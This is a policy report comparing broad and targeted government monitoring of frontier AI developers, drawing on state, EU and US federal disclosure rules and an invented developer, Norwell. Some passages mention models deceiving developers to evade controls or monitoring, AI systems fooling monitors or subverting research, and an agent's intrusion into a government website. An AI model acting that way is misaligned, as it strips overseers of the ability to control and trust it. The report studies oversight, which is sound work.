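# Monitoring frontier AI developers: broad or targeted collection of information

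## What broad and targeted monitoring of AI developers mean

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of general capability. Governments and outside assessors, such as auditors and non-profit testing groups, want to monitor these companies because dangerous developments may appear inside a company well before anyone else can see them. Broad collection, also called comprehensive collection, means gathering many kinds of information about a developer, without tying each to a named risk, and looking through it for signs of trouble. In targeted monitoring, officials first decide which dangers worry them, then gather only a few facts that bear on those dangers. Both approaches aim at early warning, which means notice of a danger soon enough for someone to reduce it.

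### The developers and what they know

How close to the frontier a company must be to count as a frontier developer is a matter of convention. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a wide set of capability tests. It counts firms that train or substantially extend such systems as developers, and excludes firms that only build products on top of them. Few companies qualify. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI in the United States, Mistral in Europe, and Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai in China. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, which argues for overseeing the industry much as governments oversee large banks, estimates that between three and six US companies work where catastrophic risks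 arise.

AI developers know a great deal that outsiders do not. Before a large training run begins, the developer knows when it should start and finish, how much computing power and what data it will use, which data centre will host it, how secure the site is, and how capable the finished model should be. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, points out that a company already has all of this because it needs it to plan the run. Training then produces test results, and use of the model produces usage records. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, add security standards and safety incidents, including near misses. Some of the most revealing information is less organised. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see meeting notes, decision logs and accounts of how computing power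 was used, and to interview staff about poorly documented matters. Employees may also have concerns they have not raised with management, which is one reason *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, calls for whistleblower protections as well as mandatory reports.

The gap between what insiders and outsiders know is widest for internal deployment, a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company, often before any public release. When a company sells a model, users complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes that internal use produces no such signals, so regulators cannot reliably find out for themselves which systems exist, what they can do or how staff use them. Internal versions also tend to have fewer safeguards and more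 permissions. Some can change the company's code or launch training runs.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, list questions that only a developer could answer. They include how long models work without a human steering them (seconds, hours or days), what share of the changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and whether the company has checked if a model can fool its monitors.

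AI developers have voluntarily published a few such figures, at times of their own choosing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total running time had been lower than the staff's total working time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's model Claude wrote more than 80% of its new code as of May 2026, and acknowledges that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

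### Four ways to be broad

The distinction between broad and targeted collection is older than the AI industry, and even people who worked with it for years found it hard to define. The National Research Council's *Bulk Collection of Signals Intelligence* (2015), a study of whether software could replace US intelligence agencies' bulk interception of communications, began with the official definition from a presidential directive, which called collection "bulk" when agencies acquired large quantities of data without selection terms. Under that definition, a search on the term "Syria" counted as targeted, though it swept in vast numbers of people of no interest, while intercepting a line that carried one person's traffic counted as bulk if nobody applied a term. The Council's committee proposed instead that collection is bulk if a significant portion of the data is unrelated to current targets.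 It admitted that "significant" is vague and described a continuum with no sharp line between bulk and targeted collection.

The same test applies fairly well to AI developers. In a targeted regime, nearly everything officials receive bears on a risk or event they named beforehand, while in a broad regime much of it does not, or does not yet. Volume alone doesn't adequately describe a monitoring regime, because a regime can be broad or narrow in at least four separate respects.

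| Dimension | Narrow setting | Broad setting |
|---|---|---|
| Range of subjects | One risk, such as help with biological weapons | Training, tests, security, internal use, staffing, management decisions |
| What triggers collection | A named event: a new model, an incident, a score over a limit | Nothing in particular; information flows in quiet periods too |
| Frequency | Once per model, or once a year | Weekly, daily or live |
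| Follow-up | Officials receive what the form asks for | Officials may demand further documents and question staff |

Many real arrangements mix these settings. FINRA, the body that polices share trading in the US, receives automated reports of every transaction in the country's securities markets. This monitoring is about as frequent as possible and needs no suspicion to trigger it, but it covers a narrow range of subjects. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* notes that such a system works only on highly standardised data and misses unexpected facts that a conversation might reveal. An accident inquiry, by contrast, begins only after a specific event, but investigators may then ask about almost anything.

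*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an example of a purely targeted design from a developer's safety policy. The company promises a set of "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold. Crossing the threshold means that a model may reach a dangerous level of capability before the next round of tests. The only indicator (an observable fact whose change signals that a particular danger is nearer) is a test score, and the reviewers marked the company down for relying on that alone. Brundage and colleagues would vary the design by subject, with a deep review of management and safety culture once or twice a year, special reviews after releases and incidents, and automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

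The right to follow up concerns what officials *may* collect more than what they routinely do. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills defines supervision as strong information-gathering powers combined with discretion over how to act on the findings. Supervisors with those powers might collect only a few figures each month but could still inspect any of a developer's records when a figure looks wrong. Whether to call this broad or targeted is largely a question of terminology, but in practice it differs considerably from both the continuous collection of large numbers of documents and a short standard form.

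### The warning chain

Collecting information does not protect anyone by itself. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* (Copple, 2024) describes a four-part chain that the defence scholar Thomas Mahnken devised for military surprise. An enemy acts, and intelligence agencies either detect the action or miss it. Analysts interpret the data correctly or misread it. Decision-makers receive the analysis and choose whether to act. If they act, they may do the wrong thing. For AI developers, it helps to add a step between analysis and decision, because an official can receive a sound analysis without taking it in. Each of the resulting five steps can fail on its own.

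1. Collection. Someone must record the event and pass the record on. Collection fails when nobody looks, or when people look at the wrong thing: in 1973 Israeli intelligence watched Egypt's air force for signs of war, while Egypt prepared to attack on the ground. The AI equivalent is a regulator who asks only about models on sale.
2. Analysis. Someone must work out what the record means. An hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor, radar operators reported approaching aircraft, and the duty officer took them for American bombers. An analyst might likewise put a jump in a developer's internal computing down to routine testing.
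3. Salience. The finding must stand out to people who could act on it. US agencies warned of the Tet Offensive and of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but by Copple's account presidents and defence leaders, busy with other policies, did not widely recognise the warnings. A true and important sentence on page 140 of a quarterly report fails in the same way.
4. Decision. Someone with authority must choose to do something. The commanders in Hawaii had several signals and waited for a clearer one. Officials facing a company that disputes their reading may wait too.
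5. Response. The action must suit the danger and come in time. Israel did call up some of its reserves in 1973, on the morning of the attack, when its plans required two days.

Copple's cases differ from AI monitoring because Egypt and Japan were enemies working to deceive, and intelligence agencies watched them from outside. With an AI developer, the first observer is the company itself, which may not have noticed the event either. OpenAI calls its measurements of research speed preliminary and says its figures on agent use cover most usage but not all. Government collection therefore depends on what the firm has already collected, and on the firm's staff to sort and summarise it, since no supervisor could read everything a large developer writes down.

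### An invented developer

Suppose a fictional company called Norwell employs 500 researchers and sells one model. It finishes training a successor, decides not to sell it yet, and gives it to the researchers instead. The new model begins to speed up Norwell's research sharply.

Two governments are monitoring the company Norwell. The first runs a broad regime, under which it receives weekly reports on computing use, monthly figures on how staff review AI-written code, all internal test results and the safety committee's minutes, and its officials may question anyone. The second runs a targeted regime with one indicator, the model's score on a set of AI research tasks. Norwell must report the score when it finishes a model and every 90 days after that, an interval Charnock and colleagues suggest for such tests. A score triggers an alert if it implies that the model could do a researcher's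 whole job unaided.

| Week | Inside Norwell | The broad regime receives | The targeted regime receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Researchers get the new model | Notice of the deployment and all test results | A score below the alert threshold |
| 4 | Agents work three hours for every human hour | Accounts showing computing power moving to internal use | Nothing |
| 6 | Human experts now review 40% of changes to the training system, down from 90% | Nothing on this until the monthly figures in week 8 | Nothing |
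| 9 | The model finds a method that halves the computing needed for a given result | Test results, and one line in the minutes | Nothing |
| 13 | A new training run is under way, months ahead of plan | The plans for the run | A score above the threshold, and an alert |

On paper the broad regime is nine weeks ahead, since it has a relevant fact in week 4, but it is much less certain that its officials would recognise that fact. AI companies reallocate computing power for many reasons. OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August 2026 after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities, and in the following week the computing assigned to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Researchers moved much of the freed capacity to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. An official who tracked only the total for these training workloads would have seen almost no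 change, while one who tracked only Astra might have concluded that research was coming to a stop. Norwell's shift in week 4 could just as easily have an innocent explanation, and officials would receive it among dozens of other figures. The broad regime can also miss anything that Norwell's staff don't write down or that they play down in a summary. Its best chance is probably that an official finds the review figures in week 8 strange and asks a researcher about them.

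The targeted regime produces a single number above a threshold that officials set in advance, which is much harder to overlook. But it comes too late to influence the new training run because the indicator was poorly chosen. Norwell's test measures a model working alone, whereas the speed-up came from 500 people each directing several agents. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that such scores can show that automation is getting closer without showing how far off it is. They add that scores depend heavily on the software around the model, which could explain why the same model passes the threshold in week 13 and not in week 0. The threshold is a problem too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an outside assessment of an Anthropic risk report, raises the possibility that research accelerates substantially before AI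 can do all of it. An alert tied to full automation would not go off during that period.

With a different indicator, the second government would have been warned first. If it had required a weekly figure for the share of training-system changes that human experts review, with an alert at 50%, it would have had its warning in week 6, two weeks before the broad regime received the same fact in its monthly bundle. Targeted monitoring can therefore be both faster and clearer if it tracks the right indicator. Chan and colleagues propose 14 candidates, from how researchers use their time to how many times AI systems tried to subvert the research process, and advise reading them in combination. For example, more use of AI in high-stakes decisions together with more defects in AI-written work should worry an official more than either alone. Nobody has yet shown which of these measures gives reliable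 warning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) states that the field lacks real-time indicators that would give early warning of rapid capability gains, and that developers are best placed to measure the first signs.

Both governments would then have the same difficulty deciding how much acceleration is too much. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that although Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on the automation of their research, neither has proposed a value that would trigger limits. Developers also publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), these differ substantially between companies, and there is no reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

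### Why there is no direct test

It is hard to test experimentally whether broad collection or targeted monitoring more often gives officials usable warning, because there are too few developers to assign to each and the most important dangers are rare or have never happened. Companies also behave differently when they expect scrutiny, so a quiet year might mean that monitoring worked or that there was nothing to find. Success is also hard to measure because a warning that leads to effective action prevents the event that would have confirmed it.

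Intelligence agencies have far more cases to draw on, but they have not settled the matter either. The National Research Council committee was asked to develop measures for comparing bulk with targeted collection. It reported that the two mostly complement each other, and that such measures might not be particularly relevant because decisions about collection depend on how policymakers perceive the threat.

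The remaining evidence is indirect, and each kind bears on a different part of the chain. Decision theory can help determine when an extra piece of information is worth having and how false alarms affect the people who receive them. Past intelligence failures show which step failed, though in cases where an enemy was trying to hide. Evaluations of surveillance programmes come closest to comparing broad and targeted collection, but those programmes searched for a few individuals among millions, and there are only about nine frontier developers. Banking and nuclear power are the closest institutional parallels, because officials have had standing access to private companies in both industries for decades. However, both industries have agreed measures of risk, such as the estimated frequency of damage to a reactor's core, and AI has no equivalent. The AI incidents of 2026 involve the relevant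 companies and technology, but there are few of them, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from the developers' own accounts.

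## What developers must now disclose, and to whom

No federal law in the United States generally requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models. The broadcaster CNA explained in September 2026 that a company that finds something alarming in testing may have no clear duty to make it public, unless the finding also involves a data breach, investors, harm to consumers or the rules of a particular industry. Some general laws apply, such as the rule that a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Duties specific to frontier developers come from individual states and the European Union, and most other disclosure is voluntary.

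### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, including their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Because the computing threshold is fixed, more models will cross it as computing gets cheaper, whereas Brundage and colleagues' definition of the frontier moves with the best systems. The state's Department of Technology must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definition.

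Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report can be short, but it must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use.

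Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

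The act counts a risk as "catastrophic" only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

These incident-reporting rules provide weak early warning. Deception by a model is the only kind of incident that developers must report before anyone is harmed, and the developer is the first to judge whether the deception has materially increased risk. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer does not have to file an incident report with the state until somebody is hurt. A developer would not usually have to report an AI agent that broke into another company's computers either, as long as the agent injured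 nobody, did limited damage and did not deceive its own developer.

Large developers must also send the same office a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The act does not set out what an assessment should contain, but it requires each large developer to publish and follow a safety policy explaining how it manages the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A company therefore can't skip assessments it has promised, but how useful the summaries are to officials depends heavily on what the company promised.

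When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The act defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so developers don't have to publish these summaries for models they keep inside the company. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the full text for five years.

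The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports. The office or the state's Attorney General may then pass them to the Governor, the Legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. The list of documents they may forward does not include the internal-use summaries. The act gives the office no express power to demand more documents, question staff or stop a model. The Attorney General may sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer has the same duty to report incidents, but the act sets no penalty for failing to report.

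Two other channels depend less on the company's judgement. Members of the public may report incidents through the same confidential portal as developers, on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents may also tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to public safety, and developers may not punish them for it. These employees do not have to show that an incident has occurred, so their reports could arrive earlier than the company's and include matters that no form covers.

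### New York and other states

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a legal summary that describes the reporting deadline as a marked departure from California's. The amending text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same thresholds and four kinds of critical safety incident as California's law, but gives developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so a company cannot gain time by prolonging its investigation.

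In New York, disclosures will go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. Large developers must send it the same summaries of risk from internal use that California requires, and must do so quarterly unless the office agrees to another schedule. Unlike its Californian counterpart, the office is explicitly allowed to share those summaries with other government bodies. Large developers must also file a statement of their ownership every two years, name three contacts for official questions, and pay a share of the office's costs. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

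New York's office can also write rules that require developers to report more, including information about what happened after an incident, so reports could cover more subjects without a new statute. It is not known whether the office will use this power. The act does not otherwise give the office's staff a general right to inspect a company's records.

Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, notes that among other states, Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028, while Connecticut has a narrower law that covers whistleblowers and internal channels for reporting risks.

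### The European Union

The EU's AI Act gives officials stronger powers to follow up than either state law does. It presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then assess and reduce the model's systemic risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), by an AI governance consultant, contrasts the EU threshold with the 10²⁶ figure common in American proposals. It notes that either number works only as a screen, because later training that uses little computing can make a model more capable without taking it over the threshold.

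A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter give the AI Office their safety framework, and a report on each model's risks and safeguards by the time they put the model on the EU market. The deadline for an initial incident report depends on the harm:

| Incident | Deadline after the company becomes aware |
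|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Developers that sign the code must report a stolen model within days, even if nobody has been hurt. Those that do not sign are still bound by the AI Act, but must show in some other way that they comply.

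The AI Office may demand documents and further information from a developer to check compliance. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it may evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers come close to supervision as Wills uses the term, but they are tied to the developer's legal duties, which mainly concern models it puts on the EU market.

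### Testing for the US government

The White House has asked developers for access to their models. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It orders several agencies to build a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out or support cyber operations. The Director of the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

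Developers may ask whether a model they are still building would count. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners", organisations that receive a model early, for example to protect critical infrastructure. The public release may come later. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval before a company publishes a model.

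How the arrangement works is largely secret. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the capability threshold is classified. The framework setting out the procedure is unclassified, but a White House official said this did not oblige the government to share it with everyone. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether companies hand over anything besides the model, such as their own test results, or what happens if the testers find something dangerous.

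Voluntary testing of this kind predates the order. According to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a US government testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine new models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements.

The order itself gives the government no power to hold back a model, but officials can use other laws. De Mooy notes that during the eight weeks when agencies were drafting the framework, an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

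### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that the signatories accepted:

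1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and the possibility that a model hacks into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
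4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company acts on them.

All of this information stays with the company and its auditor. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord creates no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. The accord also does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test. The Cato Institute, a think tank that broadly welcomes the accord, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission might still be able to punish a company that broke its promises, because the companies made them publicly and the commission polices deceptive business practices.

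The signatories agreed on deadlines at a meeting with officials on 3 December, according to the White House account quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). SpaceX attended in place of xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The White House now describes the auditor's task as monitoring model safety, which is potentially broader than the task in the accord, since an auditor can find a company's controls satisfactory without examining a model.

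A separate government task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It will consult AI companies, but the accord gives it no right to their internal information.

### Proposals in Congress and Australia

Several bills before Congress would make reporting compulsory. Bipartisan proposals include incident reporting, independent audits, tests before release and ways to shut down dangerous systems, according to Tam, who noted in November that none had become law. One bill would require companies to report attempts by models to evade human oversight. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders when it receives a report of a serious incident.

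Australia's government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate too. The same day, it released the recommendations of a review of an OpenAI agent's intrusion into a government health website. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists six proposed duties. Frontier AI companies operating in Australia would have to maintain security throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, notify the government of incidents "rapidly", publish safety frameworks and adapt to new rules. A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

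The government has not yet published a bill, a starting date or a test for which companies are covered. It has not defined "rapidly" or said which incidents are notifiable. It has accepted the review's 18 recommendations, which include considering compulsory, time-limited reports of misaligned behaviour and exploring legal protection for companies that report near misses. If Parliament enacts both ideas, Australian officials could hear about dangerous behaviour that falls well short of California's definition of an incident.

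### Assessors inside the companies

Private organisations have the widest access. Some work as embedded assessors, outside evaluators with continuing access to a developer's staff, systems or documents. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit testing group, access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

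OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and can ask an assessor to delay publication. A delay could be harmful if the finding is urgent, since a government that relies on the published report would also have to wait.

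METR resembles a bank examiner in its access but not in its authority. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its conduct. METR can ask questions and publish most of what it finds, but it has no legal power to compel an answer or impose a penalty. Its access also depends on a company's consent, which the company could presumably withdraw.

### How broad each arrangement is

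The table places each arrangement on the four dimensions of breadth.

| Arrangement | Range of subjects | Trigger | Frequency | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Incident, release or calendar date | Within 15 days of an incident; summaries quarterly by default | No express power to demand more |
| New York, from January 2027 | As California, plus ownership | As California | Within 72 hours of an incident; summaries quarterly by default | Office may add reporting rules |
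| EU | Systemic risks, safeguards and security | Computing threshold, release or incident | Per model, and 2 to 15 days after an incident | AI Office may demand documents and test models |
| Executive Order 14409 | Cyber capabilities | A model that meets a classified threshold | Up to 30 days per model | Not public |
| White House Accord | Controls on capabilities and alignment | Standing commitment | Largely unset | Board committee only |
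| Australia (proposed) | Security, serious risks and incidents | Incidents; otherwise undecided | Undecided | Regulator with penalties; other powers undecided |
| METR at Anthropic | Potentially most of the company's safety-related work | Nothing in particular | Continuing | METR's staff can pursue questions themselves |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Agreed separately with each | Set by agreement | Continuing | Within the agreed scope |

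The government arrangements lean towards targeted monitoring. They cover risks named in advance, and companies provide most of the information when they release a model or when something goes wrong. The exception is the internal-use summaries, which also arrive between these events, but the company writes them. Broad collection by an outsider exists mainly at Anthropic, through METR, and perhaps at OpenAI, depending on how much OpenAI allowed each assessor to examine. The organisations with the most access therefore have the least power to act on what they find, beyond telling others.

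### What governments still do not receive

Even if the invented developer Norwell is large enough to fall under California's act, it has no duty to tell the state that its researchers are using the new model. The state would not learn of the surge in agents' work in week 4 or the fall in human review in week 6. If Norwell had assessed the risk from this use and kept to the quarterly schedule, a summary of the assessment would reach the Office of Emergency Services around week 13, when the next training run would already be under way.

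New York's office would receive much the same summary, and the 72-hour deadline would not apply because no critical safety incident had occurred. The federal testers look for cyber capability in models approaching release, so a model that speeds up research inside the company might never reach them. In Europe, the report on a model's risks is due when the company puts the model on the market. The AI Office could question Norwell before then, but it would need a reason to do so. Under the accord, Norwell's auditor might notice the fall in human review and, if so, would report it to the board. An assessor with METR's access would have the best chance of seeing the change as it happened.

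No government routinely receives the figures on computing use, agents' work and human review that would have revealed this change. The two states also don't ask developers to report near misses or give advance notice of large training runs. EU officials get some notice of training through the two-week notification that a model has crossed, or will cross, a computing threshold, but the notification includes little about how the company will use the model.

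Nobody outside government can yet tell how much has been reported through the existing channels. California has not published a count of incident reports. From 1 January 2027, it must publish an annual summary of anonymous, aggregated information about them, and the Attorney General must publish a similar one about reports from employees. New York's first summary will follow in 2028. California's first count may well be zero, because the act covers few companies and most of its definitions of an incident require a high level of harm. Readers could not tell from a zero whether the year was safe or whether models misbehaved often but hurt nobody.

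## The arguments for wide access and for chosen indicators

Researchers, advocacy groups and AI companies have proposed many ways to give governments more of this information, but they disagree about how far officials should decide in advance what to look for. Advocates of wide access think that nobody can write an adequate list of danger signs, and that companies would learn to satisfy any fixed list. Advocates of chosen indicators worry more about officials' limited time and about what officials might do with an open-ended right to look.

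### An early plan for government measurement

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) made an early case for broad monitoring. Whittlestone was a researcher at Cambridge, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic. They argued that AI kept surprising governments even though researchers had worked on technologies such as facial recognition and faked video for years, largely in the open. They wanted officials to track published research, test scores, computing power, funding, and harm from systems already in use. Some of this information would give early warning. For example, tracking where companies used large amounts of computing power could help officials tell which ones were likely to build highly capable systems.

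The plan covered many subjects but, according to a footnote, would give governments only the access an ordinary customer has, not companies' internal information. It therefore depended on companies publishing their work, and they now publish much less. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank that issued 23 recommendations on automated AI research in August 2026, notes that in 2020 OpenAI described the design, training and data of its GPT-3 model in detail. Much of what Whittlestone and Clark wanted to count is now confidential, so later advocates of broad collection ask for access to the companies themselves.

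### Whether anyone can list the danger signs

The main argument for breadth is that a list of indicators leaves out whatever nobody has thought of. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the law should apply to whole companies instead of particular models, partly because measures tied to models go out of date. It could cover, for example, companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A 2024 California bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Shortly after the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, a model that gave better answers when given more computing power to work on a question. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

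Some dangers come from how a developer operates rather than from a model's properties. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, fail to vet new employees, or quietly abolish an internal safety check. Two models might also be dangerous only in combination, if one is a capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Officials who received separate test results for each model might miss this danger.

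These examples show that a short list will be incomplete, but they don't show that officials would find the missing items by collecting more information. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought of each danger in advance, so a regulator could add staff vetting, or the use of models in combination, to the list of required disclosures. A danger nobody has imagined is harder to list, but officials would also find it harder to recognise in a pile of documents.

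Wider collection has a clearer advantage when several facts that look harmless separately are alarming together, or when officials learn only later what they should have looked for. In the second case, officials need access to old records, but they need not have received them at the time. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026), a blueprint by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would have developers keep internal records of their automated research, which examiners could open if a regular filing raised questions.

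A government that regulates whole companies must still decide how much information to collect. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on whether oversight should be light or as intensive as nuclear inspection, and acknowledge that they may disagree with each other. In their modest example, a developer would disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and would report especially risky decisions in between. Such open-ended questions could reveal a danger that no official had named, but the developer would decide what counts as major.

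### Gaming a fixed report

Bennett, who wrote the essay on dedicated continuous supervision, argues that the more predictable a reporting requirement is, the more easily a company can meet it while ignoring its purpose. He considers the power to demand any relevant information the strongest defence against this. But he is unsure which features make an industry prone to such gaming, or whether AI has any of them besides the large sums at stake.

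If the government set an alert for when experts reviewed fewer than 50% of training-system changes, managers at Norwell could game it by asking the same few experts to approve hundreds of changes a day. The reported figure would stay at 90%, but the experts would no longer review the changes carefully. ARI tries to prevent this by also asking whether the volume and speed of AI output still allow a supervisor to assess each action properly. Somebody would probably have to question the reviewers or watch them work to find out, which is an argument for at least some deeper access.

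Companies can also avoid creating the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal guidance warning companies that an engineer's email about a design fault could later help an opponent in court. Wide access might strengthen the incentive to keep such concerns out of writing, since officials could read whatever staff wrote down. Bennett concedes that even in finance, where staff must use work accounts so that supervisors can read their messages, two people can talk privately in person.

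Casper and colleagues would respond by requiring certain documents from every developer, whether or not anyone suspects a particular danger. These would include internal risk assessments, records of computing use and procedures for shutting a model down. ARI would also guarantee that no developer faces a penalty merely for a truthful disclosure. Both remedies are compatible with a list of documents fixed in advance. The risk of gaming is therefore a clearer argument for unannounced checks on a company's reports than for continuous collection on every subject.

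### Learning by looking

Wills argues that supervisors who read internal documents and sit in on meetings gradually learn how a company works, which helps them spot problems that public information would not reveal. Bennett gives the example of the US Federal Reserve, which in 2014 had a dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such teams ask managers questions that would be hard to put on a form, like "How did you get comfortable with that decision?" In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) add that governments need years to recruit experts and set up secure ways to handle information, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable would start too late.

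But officials can gain experience without collecting everything. Winter and Bullock would begin with light reporting and add audits later. They point to a rule proposed under President Biden, which they estimate would have required about five companies to email the Commerce Department once every few months. IFP would build expertise by giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing centre, a budget of at least $84 million a year.

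Wills and Bennett both worry that close contact can also lead to regulatory capture, in which officials put the interests of the industry they oversee above those of the public. Some officials hope for a better-paid job at a company they oversee, while others come to share its view of what is normal. Bennett accepts that supervision is more vulnerable to capture than standardised rules are, because supervisors have more discretion and do much of their work in secret. He would borrow remedies from banking, such as moving supervisors between companies at least every five years. But rotation also loses some of the knowledge that supervisors gain from close contact.

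### Danger between releases

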